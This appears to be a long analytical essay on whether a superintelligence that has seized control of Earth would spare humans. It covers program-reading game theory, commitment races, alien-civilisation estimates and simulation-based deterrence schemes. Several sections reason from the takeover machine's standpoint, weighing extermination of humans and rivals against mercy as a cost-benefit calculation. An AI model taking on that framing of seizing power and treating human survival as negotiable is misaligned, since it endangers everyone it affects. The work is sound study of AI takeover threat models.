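An arrangement without inspectors would have to rest on what each agent can work out about the others. Game theorists have studied an extreme case in which the players are programs that read each other's code before acting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains it with two imaginary programs playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. Two copies will cooperate and no other program can exploit them, but one extra space in either copy's code would make both defect.

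FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here S is "both FairBots cooperate", and a proof of S would make it true because each FairBot cooperates when it can prove that the other will.

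1. Suppose that a proof of S exists.
2. Each FairBot would find it, and so learn that the other cooperates.
3. Each would then cooperate, which makes S true.
4. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
6. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

A real program cannot search for proofs forever, but versions that check only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate with their copies if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. Other programs simulate their opponent and copy what it does. They occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them do not simulate each other endlessly. 9-tsiak's talk with its imagined elder is closer to simulation than to proof search.

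Payor's lemma, a newer result, proves cooperation without Löb's theorem. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it with a group of people. The group counts as trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it has verified that it will. If the group can verify that it will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy, then the lemma implies that it cooperates.

1. A group that cooperates is trustworthy, since it does what it would have verified.
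2. A group that has verified its cooperation can therefore verify its trustworthiness.
3. By the assumption, it then cooperates. So verified cooperation leads to actual cooperation, which is what trustworthiness means.
4. The group has now verified that it is trustworthy, so it cooperates.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses the lemma to prove cooperation among several agents, and estimates that these proofs are about three times as efficient as earlier ones.

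For the sparing rule, the group would be all the agents in the ranking, and each would cooperate by sparing those ranked below it. The lemma shows that the agents need not wait for one another indefinitely, but it assumes that they already cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy. The strongest agent would be better off with a different policy, and the lemma gives it no reason to adopt this one.

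The agents would also need to know a lot about each other. The results in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) apply to institutions that can fully see each other's true operating procedures. Even then, according to *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a small difference in the strength of two agents' proof systems can decide whether an agreement based on Löb's theorem succeeds.

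Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that have only a set of probabilities about which program they are facing. A player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. They prove that if both players can do this, the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, lead to the same outcomes as in the ordinary game without program-reading, so in a prisoner's dilemma both players defect. In their experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and a simulated evolutionary process also selected more of it.

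A machine that no distant agent can observe is free to kill its makers without changing what any superior believes about it. On this theorem, it has no reason to hold back. But the theorem assumes that one player can change its program while the other's stays the same, and a superrational agent doubts that it can deviate alone. Between strangers, then, the proofs do not replace the correlation on which the acausal argument depends. They show what agents could achieve if they could read each other. (A superior that ran tests could get some of the same information; see *Could a possible simulator take the place of the stronger agent?*)

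Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* proposes that a civilisation can ask which norms civilisations in general would support after reflecting on the same question. This is less demanding than modelling other civilisations one by one. Critch thinks that moral philosophers have long been asking roughly this question, and that its circularity is as harmless as in Payor's lemma. His main candidates are norms about boundaries, such as a norm that aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. A rule against seizing a weaker species' planet would fit well among them.

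One commenter objected that simulation was supposed to create a link between agents who would otherwise have none. Without simulation, a civilisation can cooperate only with those whose choices are already connected to its own. Another commenter thought that agents would care less about such norms as they became more powerful. Doubt about their own rank might restrain them, and so might others who accepted losses to punish violations, but the commenter saw no reason why these restraints should exactly offset the extra power. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey the norms, and he does not offer the norms as a solution to AI risk.

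### Trade or extortion?

Older Brother backs its last demand with a threat to destroy 9-tsiak. This is a trade if Older Brother would have taken 9-tsiak's stars anyway, because it is then offering mercy in return for compliance. It is extortion if Older Brother would otherwise have left 9-tsiak alone, and must now cross a galaxy to carry out an attack that gains it nothing. Alexander's story supports either reading, because 9-tsiak expects destruction from the start but objects to this particular threat as pointless.

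The distinction matters because an agent known to reject extortion gives nobody a reason to try it. An updateless agent could adopt that policy in advance and keep to it even when a threat turned out to be real. The reader hlynkacg argued similarly that Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it, has power only over those who grant it that power. But refusal deters only a threatener that predicts it. An elder that settled its policy a billion years ago without considering how others would respond might attack anyway.

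Making threats is dangerous too. Another reader, deciusbrutus, argued that no sane AI would let a second one expand if it knew that the second had committed to doing as much harm as possible to anyone who had not made the right promises. Older Brother can safely advertise its threat only if nobody can stop it first.

An agent that gives in to imaginary threats also has to choose among them. In a mock broadcast to alien AIs, a reader called Jacob announces that he is founding a political party to secretly build a weapon. The weapon will annihilate every civilisation that does not promise within ten seconds to be nice to humans and send them chocolate. He admits that he will probably fail, and asks whether the aliens want to take the risk. Unless the machine has some reason to think Older Brother more likely than a superior that punishes mercy, the two threats cancel out.

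### Racing to commit first

Threats favour whoever makes a binding commitment before learning what the other side has done, as Kokotajlo discusses in *The Commitment Races problem*. For example, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one throws her steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other has to swerve. If both throw their wheels out at once, they crash.

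Kokotajlo argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences will bully anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to anyone whose threats they believe. Each is therefore tempted to commit early, before it knows much. Becoming updateless does not end the race to commit first, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. An agent is late if it learns of another's commitment before making its own, regardless of clock time. An elder could be billions of years old and still be late if it studied how young machines behave before choosing a policy.

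Two AIs could end up at war even if both meant to be fair. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but use different formulas for a fair split. Suppose they have 100 star systems to divide. The first AI can use all of them, the second can use at most 50, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first AI gets about 67 and the second about 33. If the first has committed to demanding 67 and the second to demanding 50, each will see the other as a bully, and neither can back down.

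The unclear boundary of a species' home could cause the same trouble. Suppose a machine leaves humans only the Earth, but its superior is committed to destroying every machine that takes a species' solar system. The superior will then destroy it for a breach it did not know it had committed. 9-tsiak accepts its terms within moments of waking, which may be the best time to insure itself but is a bad time to choose definitions it can never change.

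*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from 2025, argues that the time pressure is overstated. A machine that expects no visitors for a million years has time to think, but the long wait does not necessarily make it safer to be undecided if others base their own commitments on predictions of what it will do. It is also unclear whether more thought would lead agents to agree. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that updateless agents with different initial beliefs may adopt incompatible policies, and its author knows of no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge.

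### Would it be safer to kill every rival?

An agent that kills every younger machine, and every species that might build one, avoids the difficulties of records and definitions. Whether this benefits the agent depends on what its superiors are like. Suppose a fraction *f* of them spare only machines that spared others, while the rest destroy everyone. If the first group never misjudges a record, the agent can expect to gain *p* × *f* × *b* by sparing humans. It loses *c*, plus the expected damage *d* from leaving alive a species that could build a competitor.

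If *b* is a thousand times *c*, *p* is one in ten and humans pose no danger, sparing them is worthwhile when *f* is above 1 per cent. If *d* is nine times *c*, *f* must be above 10 per cent. If *d* is a hundred times *c*, sparing them is not worthwhile even if every superior checks records. Either mercy or extermination can persist once it is common. If most superiors check records, a machine that kills weaker agents is in danger. If most exterminate, a machine that spares them gets little in return and leaves possible rivals alive. The case for sparing therefore depends on some reason to expect that most superiors check.

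The reader suntzuanime, who proposed extermination, suggested that it would also let the machine infer its rank. In this argument, any older exterminator would already have killed the machine, so a survivor must be the oldest. Chevron replied that an older machine might exist whose light had not yet arrived. Survival shows only that no exterminator has reached the machine so far. A machine that stronger agents had deliberately spared would also have survived.

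An exterminator must also find everybody. Naclador thought a late arrival should hide and slowly catch up, assuming that older machines grow more slowly as they age. A single survivor might therefore become almost as powerful as the exterminator and have good reason to strike before it was found.

Even if extermination is riskier for any one agent, merciful agents might grow more slowly and lose. How far they would fall behind depends on their stage of growth. Jules, another reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, expected a superintelligence to grow exponentially while it improved itself and took nearby resources, and then only about as fast as it could reach new solar systems. An agent that starts one year late and then expands at a steady speed for a million years fills a volume only three parts in a million smaller than if it had started on time. Leaving alone one star system in a million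 would cut its territory by one more part in a million.

In the early stage, a delay can matter far more. If a machine doubles its power every month, a month's delay leaves it with half the power of a rival that did not wait, and a year's delay leaves it 4,096 times weaker. A machine competing with another on the same planet might not dare to wait. Waiting carries little risk if the rival is in another star system, because the two are unlikely to have started within a year of each other. If each could have started at any time in the same million years, the chance that a one-year delay makes the machine lose its lead is about one in a million.

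### When the weak can hit back

A weaker party that can do enough damage does not have to rely on mercy. Whether it can depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. In Perrin's third case, nobody can destroy resources quickly, so the weaker side cannot burn its own stars to keep them from an invader. Its best plan is to enjoy them until the invader arrives.

The story's readers disagreed about which case is realistic. moridinamael thought that attack would usually be easier, since even humans can put hydrogen bombs on missiles. Perrin replied that most of a star system's resources are in the star, and that he did not know how anyone could use up the star's energy quickly. According to EGI, powerful lasers could destroy ordinary missiles at several times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, though projectiles close to the speed of light might be much harder to stop. moridinamael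 answered that the weaker side would not need to break through, because a constant stream of fast projectiles would force the stronger side to keep using resources on defence, and giving up some territory might use fewer.

This kind of leverage would be of little use to humans once a machine had disarmed them, and it could be dangerous before then. If attack is easy, humans who can already cripple the machine may be able to demand terms, but humans who might soon be able to cripple it give it a reason to strike first. Easy attack makes *d* larger in the comparison above.

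It also changes what the machine has to fear from stronger agents. A machine that can badly damage a stronger agent may be able to deter it from attacking, however the machine has treated weaker agents. One that can defend its star system against anyone has no superior in the sense used here, because no other agent could destroy it with little loss to itself. The sparing rule matters most to a machine that can neither retaliate nor defend itself.

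## How likely is a stronger agent that could ever arrive?

A machine has a causal reason to fear a stronger agent only if one exists, can reach the machine, and is still stronger when it arrives. In the sparing condition, *p* × *r* × *b* > *c*, *p* is the chance that all three are true. If each has an even chance given the ones before it, *p* is one in eight. If any of them has a one-in-a-million chance, *p* is at most one in a million.

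### Does anybody else exist?

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", are rare but already hold much of the universe. In their model, a grabby civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, keeps civilisations like ours from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

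The argument starts from the date when humans appeared. If life has to pass through *n* "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. (Cancer follows a similar law, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become malignant.) With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 64. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long, so nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future, which makes humans look strangely early.

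Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline for new civilisations. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, nobody can appear in empty space after that, so anyone who sees an empty sky must live early. The researchers use the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps, the present date to estimate how often grabby civilisations appear, and the fact that astronomers have not seen any to estimate how fast they expand. A slowly expanding one would typically cover a patch of sky much larger than the full Moon. A very fast one arrives soon after its first light does, so few observers see it before then.

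"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and one that started from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The hard steps have drawn the most criticism. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that the evolution of beings like humans was more predictable than the model implies. In that case humans may not be early, and no deadline is needed to explain when they appeared. That would remove the main reason to trust these particular numbers, but it would not make stronger agents unlikely, since easier evolution should produce more of them. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) compares a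 simplified version of the deadline, in which no observers arise after a cut-off date, with other explanations of why humans exist where and when they do. This version does poorly because it cannot explain why humans live around a star like the Sun.

Kipping's model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) has no hard steps. Every galaxy has the same small, constant chance of producing a self-spreading technology, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If the technology spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, it fills half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million has ever produced it. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. (Hanson and colleagues need many more starting points, largely because most civilisations in their model start late and have had little time to spread.) By Kipping's formula, ten times as many starting points would take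 the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full. So for most rates, the universe is either almost empty of expanders or almost full of them.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that our galaxy could easily be empty of other civilisations. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and has practically no chance of containing none. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws make the whole product tiny.

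Sandberg and colleagues think that estimates of how readily life begins should span at least 200 orders of magnitude. Before taking into account that humans have found no one else, they calculate a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that this ignores the one civilisation known to exist, our own. They discard any estimate that gives humans less than a 5 per cent chance of having appeared anywhere in the observable universe. In their reconstruction of the earlier calculation, this cuts the share of estimates on which humans are probably alone there from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent. Even if the observable universe would contain only one civilisation on average, they calculate a 42 per cent chance of at least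 one more, given that humans exist. However, they are counting civilisations that send out detectable signals, and many of those might never travel to other stars.

It is disputed whether humans can treat their own existence as evidence of how common civilisations are. If the universe is far larger than the part anyone can observe, observers will exist somewhere even if life is extremely rare, and they will always find at least one civilisation, their own. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival principles. Under the self-indication assumption, an observer favours hypotheses that make her own existence more likely, usually those with many observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she had been picked at random from the observers who exist, which often favours hypotheses with fewer observers. Brewer and colleagues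 combine elements of both and conclude that the early start of life on Earth does not rule out that life is very rare.

For expanding civilisations, Kipping finds that the self-indication assumption favours a universe about 63 per cent full. Few observers arise if expanders are much rarer than this implies, and if they are much more common, they leave almost nowhere for new observers to arise. The self-sampling assumption, applied only to the fact that humans live in an unfilled region, barely favours any answer over another. A new machine would also have to choose between these assumptions, and its estimate of *p* could depend heavily on its choice.

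### Could it ever get here?

Space between distant galaxies is stretching, and the stretching is speeding up. A probe that keeps a constant speed *u* relative to the galaxies it passes therefore makes less and less headway. Kipping's model tracks its progress in comoving distance, which factors out the stretching and equals ordinary distance today. If *a* is the size of the universe relative to its present size, the probe covers *u*/*a* of comoving distance per unit of time. As *a* grows exponentially, the total comoving distance covered approaches a limit. The table applies his formula over unlimited time to a civilisation that sets out now, using his figure of one galaxy per 100 cubic megaparsecs.

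| Speed | Farthest distance it can ever reach | Share of the observable universe | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the speed of light | 16 billion light years | 4% | 5 billion |
| Half the speed of light | 8 billion light years | 0.5% | 600 million |
| A tenth of the speed of light | 1.6 billion light years | 0.004% | 5 million |

The same limits apply to anyone setting out towards Earth now. If one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilisation, about 600 of these civilisations could reach it travelling at half the speed of light. If only one in a hundred billion does, probably none will ever arrive, though others may well exist. Sandberg and colleagues end by suggesting that other civilisations are "quite possibly beyond the cosmological horizon and forever unreachable."

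An agent that set out long ago can reach more distant places than one that sets out now. If it left at nearly the speed of light when the universe was 4.5 billion years old, it could eventually reach Earth from a place that is now about 30 billion light years away. A machine on Earth could never reach that place, so a stronger agent may come from somewhere the machine cannot visit.

In one respect, a stronger agent becomes less likely to arrive as time passes. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* points out that if a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space) drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, less and less of the universe will remain observable. By Kipping's formula, the distance a civilisation could cover if it has yet to set out halves in about 11 billion years, which leaves an eighth as many galaxies within its reach.

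These limits matter less to a machine that cares about distant places, and they would not constrain a simulator (see *Could a possible simulator take the place of the stronger agent?*).

### Would it still be stronger?

In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, 9-tsiak fears a slightly older rival, which is reasonable while both are improving quickly. But physics may limit how fast a ship can travel, how much a computer can do with a given amount of energy and how destructive a weapon can be. Two civilisations near those limits would have much the same technology even if one were a billion years older. The older one might have more territory, but Jules, one of the story's readers, expected an agent's position relative to resources and rivals to matter much more than its age.

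Even a large advantage in territory might not help much. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) argues that two mature civilisations would be evenly matched when they met, because each could use only the resources close enough to the point of contact to get the news and respond. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, 100,000 galaxies fill a sphere about 230 million light years in radius. News of a battle at the edge would take 230 million years to reach the centre, and reinforcements travelling at half the speed of light would need another 460 million to arrive. A civilisation with far more galaxies than its rival would have to keep fighting for hundreds of millions of years before most of them could help.

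Attacking an occupied system would also be harder than settling an empty one. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion will always take substantial resources, and enormously more when somebody already occupies the site. According to *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), civilisations will at some point be unable to make their habitats much less vulnerable, and an attacker will struggle to be certain of destroying everything. It adds that if a civilisation has a reason to destroy another only when it has something to fear from it, the gap in technology cannot always be too great for deterrence. However, an attacker might strike before its victim became dangerous, or attack to take its stars.

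If there is a ceiling on power, mature civilisations are equally powerful, and only those still developing are weaker. A machine that has just taken control of Earth is still developing, but perhaps not for long. In one scenario that Hanson and colleagues simulate, with expansion at half the speed of light, only 1 per cent of new grabby civilisations meet another within 19 million years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, a machine that takes a million years to mature has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of meeting a stronger civilisation before then. If it takes only ten thousand years, the chance is about 1 in 190,000.

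Nobody knows the upper limit on an agent's capability or how long a machine would take to approach it. If useful discoveries continue for billions of years, older civilisations will stay ahead of younger ones, and there could be a long succession of ever stronger agents.

### A border instead of a superior

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* gives two evenly matched civilisations three options: fight, keep a border, or join together if their goals are compatible. If they expand at the same speed and stop where they meet, the difference in their starting dates determines the border. Suppose they start a billion light years apart and expand at half the speed of light, and the elder has a lead of 100 million years. If we ignore the expansion of space, the elder has covered 50 million light years when the younger sets out. They meet 525 million light years from the elder's home and 475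 million from the younger's. With equal starting dates the border would be a flat plane, but here it is a hyperboloid that curves around the younger civilisation. The younger gets less territory than it would with an equal start, but still gets nearly half of the line between them.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) finds that if a young civilisation can already see another one expanding, the other will almost always limit the young one's growth to some extent. The young civilisation may therefore know about this loss in advance.

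A machine that expects borders with its neighbours needs them only to stay on their own side, so it does not depend on mercy from a stronger agent. Every mature agent is then in the position of the first player on the donation ladder. Fear of a stronger agent no longer gives it a reason to spare weaker ones, unless it is updateless.

Peers could still make a machine's treatment of humans matter. A peer would hardly fight a war lasting millions of years to avenge them, but it might insist on a better border or refuse to join forces. A border may have to last for billions of years, and either side could be weakened during that time, for instance by a civil war. A neighbour that took this possibility seriously would want to know how the machine had treated people who could not resist, even though this is weak evidence of how it will treat an equal that can. It would want to know even more before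 merging with the machine, since it could not withdraw afterwards.

This changes the quantities in the sparing condition. If *p* is now the chance of meeting a peer, it may be high, since Hanson and colleagues expect a meeting within a couple of billion years. The benefit *b* falls from everything the machine owns to a slice of territory, but even a thousandth of 100,000 galaxies is a hundred galaxies, far more than humans need. The value of *r* is more doubtful, and it is zero if peers care only about what happens at the border.

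### What can a machine learn from an empty sky?

Searches that find nothing should make the machine more confident that it has no superior, but some are much stronger evidence than others. Sandberg and colleagues calculate how different kinds of empty search would change the odds for humans.

| Evidence | Chance that humans are alone in the galaxy | Chance that they are alone in the observable universe |
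|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlers have ever reached this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The third search depends on further guesses. Sandberg and colleagues assume a 50 per cent chance that harnessing a whole galaxy is possible and, if it is, a 1 per cent chance that a given civilisation succeeds. The last row has the greatest effect because settlers from anywhere in the galaxy have had time to arrive. A new machine would start with all this evidence from its makers, and better telescopes might not add much to it at first.

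The more likely a survey is to detect a stronger agent, the more it should reassure the machine when it finds none. Suppose the machine starts with a 50 per cent credence that an expanding civilisation lies somewhere in the region it surveys. If 90 per cent of such civilisations would be visible, a complete survey that finds nothing should reduce its credence to about 9 per cent, but only to about 47 per cent if 10 per cent would be visible.

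*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of any sign of aliens is evidence against civilisations that conspicuously transform whole galaxies, but does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Faster expansion also leaves less time to detect an agent before it arrives. If one sets out from a billion light years away at half the speed of light, its light reaches us a billion years before it does. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 10 million years. Surveys therefore rule out slow, conspicuous stronger agents first and leave the fast, quiet ones, which are the hardest to prepare for.

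The machine's fear should still fade as it grows, because it examines more places up close. If there is a limit to how powerful an agent can be, fewer of the agents it might meet could also overpower it.

### A high and a low estimate

For a high estimate of *p*, suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure that it will meet another expanding civilisation. Suppose it also believes technology has no upper limit, so the other civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of being stronger. Then *p* is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

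For a low estimate, suppose the superintelligence accepts the last row of the table, which leaves a 15 per cent chance that another civilisation exists in the observable universe. Suppose it also gives that civilisation a 1 in 10 chance of being able to reach it, and a 1 in 1,900 chance of arriving before the superintelligence matures. Then *p* is 0.15 × 0.1 × 1/1,900, or about 1 in 127,000.

The machine should spare humans if *r*, the amount by which doing so raises the chance that a superior spares it, exceeds *c*/(*p* × *b*). The table gives this threshold for two cases from earlier sections. In one, being spared is worth a thousand times what the machine gives up to spare humans. In the other, the machine gives up only the sunlight that reaches Earth and stands to keep the rest of the Sun's output.

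| Estimate of *p* | *b* is 1,000 times *c* | *b* is 2.2 billion times *c* |
|---|---|---|
| High: 0.45 | 0.0022 | about one in a billion |
| Low: 1 in 127,000 | 127, which is impossible | about 1 in 17,000 |

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, the low estimate rules out sparing in the first case, however closely a superior would tie rewards to good behaviour. It does not rule out sparing in the second case, but some superiors might punish mercy. The machine would therefore have to estimate how much sparing humans helped or hurt its chances, to within about one part in 17,000, from guesses about agents it had never seen.

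## Could a possible simulator take the place of the stronger agent?

A simulator is whoever runs the computer on which a simulated world exists. It can edit or delete anything in that world and, unlike an alien superior, would not have to travel to reach the machine. The machine could not use its telescopes to rule out a simulator, because the simulator would control what they showed. The machine also could not fool the simulator by keeping a few survivors well fed, since the simulator could look up what had happened to everyone else.

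In the sparing condition, *p* × *r* × *b* > *c*, *p* becomes the chance that the machine is inside a simulation whose owner rewards mercy. If the owner watches the machine and rewards it based on what it does, *r* is close to 1, and even a causal decision theorist has a reason to spare weaker agents. It is less clear whether anyone would run such a test, and what a simulated machine could gain by passing it.

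### Why a machine might suspect a simulation

In his 2003 simulation argument, Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of earlier periods, and that the people inside cannot tell. If there are 99 simulated worlds for every real one, someone who seems to live in such a period has only a 1 per cent chance of being in a real world. The argument fails if almost every civilisation dies out before it can run such simulations, or if almost none of the survivors wants to.

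A new superintelligence may have more reason than most agents to count this way. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, expects later civilisations to simulate the creation of the first AI many times, for research or entertainment. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) says an early AI could suspect that it is in a simulation if it believes either that nobody would build such a system in the real world without simulating others first, or that later civilisations will simulate many simple early systems.

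Suspecting that it is in a simulation does not by itself give a superintelligence a reason to spare weaker agents. According to *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), the most probable kind of simulation uses little computing power, centres on one observer, and is made for science or entertainment. Its owner might end it soon after an AI appears, because the AI would start running its own simulations and use too much computing power. Such an owner would shut down the AI whether it was kind or cruel, so *r* would be zero.

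### A message to the machine

Turchin's essay addresses the AI directly because he assumes that an AI trying to improve itself will read whatever people have written about AI. The essay is mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. Turchin asks it to behave as if someone may be testing how it treats its makers.

He builds on Rolf Nelson's 2007 promise that if humans ever created a friendly AI, it would copy the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, run the copy in a simulation, and switch it off if it destroyed the simulated humans. A real rogue AI could then never be sure it was not the copy. Nelson also promised that in 2050 he would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best in 2007, and then act as if he had made that one.

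A rogue AI that has just defeated humanity may doubt that humans could have built a friendly AI, so Turchin adds other possible testers. Developers test AI systems before releasing them, and an AI designing its own successor would want to know how the successor treats its creators. A friendly AI elsewhere in the universe might also run tests. Turchin also recommends nesting simulations to a random depth, so that an AI that broke out of one could not tell whether somebody was still watching.

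In this version, the simulator switches off machines that fail its test, so nobody has to reward good behaviour. Turchin also asks future friendly AIs to punish the machines that fail. Developers and self-improving AIs would run such tests to protect themselves, regardless of any promises, but a distant friendly AI would run them only if it cared about humans in worlds it could not reach.

Turchin gives at least a 50 per cent chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10 per cent chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10 per cent chance that the test concerns violence towards its makers. The product is 0.5 per cent. He thinks kindness to humans would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so the AI would gain at least 5,000 times what it gave up.

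That calculation assumes that a simulated machine has as much to lose as a real one. Donald Hobson, commenting on an early version, objected that an AI may care only about the real world. If it is in a simulation, nothing it does there matters to it, so it should act as if its world were real. Turchin replies that a real alien AI might be watching, and that there may be no real world outside the simulations. His most persuasive reply is that developers might release a copy of the AI into the real world only if it passed. A machine that expected this would have something real to gain, but it would need a reason to stay kind once it thought the tests were over. Turchin suggests that a simulation could give the machine false beliefs about its age and power, so one that believed it ruled a galaxy might still be awaiting release.

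Alternatively, the simulator could give the reward in the real world. Suppose a machine cares only about real resources, sees a 0.5 per cent chance that it is in a test, and would set aside a millionth of a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which is 100,000 stars. It would lose those stars in the 99.5 per cent of cases where nobody is testing it and collect the reward in the other 0.5 per cent. To break even, it would need a reward at least 199 times as large as the loss, or about 20 million real stars. Turchin's 5,000-fold gain disappears unless somebody outside the simulation is willing to give up real resources on that scale.

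### Ten planets for one

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes a four-step plan in which humans themselves would reward the AI for sparing them.

1. In some world, humans succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, and they go on to settle a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies on the verge of building AI. If computer simulations turned out to be unconvincing, they could use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
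3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it and its successors let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

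An AI that takes over a real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Leaving humans alone means giving up one planet if Earth is real and gaining ten if it is simulated, so an AI that maximizes paperclips should spare them if the chance that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven. It can still conquer everything else. As it spreads, it will increasingly doubt that anyone would simulate so large a world, but by then it will have bound itself to leave humans alone.

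Matolcsi also sketches a scale of payments. He would pay two planets if the AI merely kept some humans alive and free, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not object to. He would deduct something for each person killed during the takeover. He expects that an AI would still use weapons of mass destruction if they made it more likely to beat its rivals, because a better chance at the universe is worth more than a few planets.

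He designed the scheme to avoid extortion. An AI that fails still gets a server and a life it can be glad to have, so simulating it has not made it worse off. This matters because an updateless agent may refuse on principle to give in to threats, and Turchin's punishments would invite such a refusal.

A machine with a modest goal should be easier to persuade. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that an AI may expect the most value from ignoring the simulation hypothesis, but that a "satiable" goal, one it can almost fully achieve, would encourage it to take the hypothesis seriously. An AI that wants only to survive gains almost nothing from one more planet but would lose a lot if someone switched it off. Matolcsi at first hoped that such an AI might hand the whole universe to humans in return for guaranteed survival. Commenters replied that other simulators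 could make it similar offers, and he came to agree that this more ambitious bargain would probably fail.

### Could humans afford it?

Ten planets is an arbitrary figure. The necessary payment depends on how often humans succeed. Suppose they succeed in a fraction *w* of the worlds that resemble ours, and in each of those worlds pay out *T* planets in total to simulated AIs. An AI with linear utility that leaves humans one planet in every world where they fail does better on average if

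*w* × *T* > 1 − *w*, or *T* > (1 − *w*)/*w*.

The number of simulations makes no difference to this AI if the total reward is the same. It values a million simulations that give it ten planets each the same as one that gives it ten million. Several commenters concluded from this that the simulations add nothing to the argument. Matolcsi would run many of them anyway, because the first AI to take over may reason more like an ordinary person, who would give more weight to probably being in a simulation than to a small chance of a huge reward.

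The AI may also lose more than a planet, because sparing humans could delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. The table shows what humans would have to give up in each world where they succeed, assuming all these worlds are the same size.

| Share of worlds where humans succeed | Payment if the AI gives up one planet | Payment if it gives up a year |
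|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million of the universe |
| 10% | 9 planets | 9 parts in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 planets | about 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about a million planets | about 1 per cent |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | about 4 × 10²² planets | more than the whole universe |

Matolcsi thinks people would readily give one ten-millionth of their resources. That would cover a year's delay if humans succeed in at least one world in eleven, or a month's delay if they succeed in at least one in 121.

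The last row reflects Nate Soares's objection that success or failure might already be largely settled. If humans in a doomed world were 75 coin flips away from success, the survivors would struggle to buy back a single star. Matolcsi answered that the payers could come from civilisations that have differed from ours for as long as two centuries, provided that some of their members had the same fear and the same idea. Soares replied that these civilisations would have many more lost populations to rescue. But there would also be more of these civilisations, and the formula depends only on the ratio of successes to failures.

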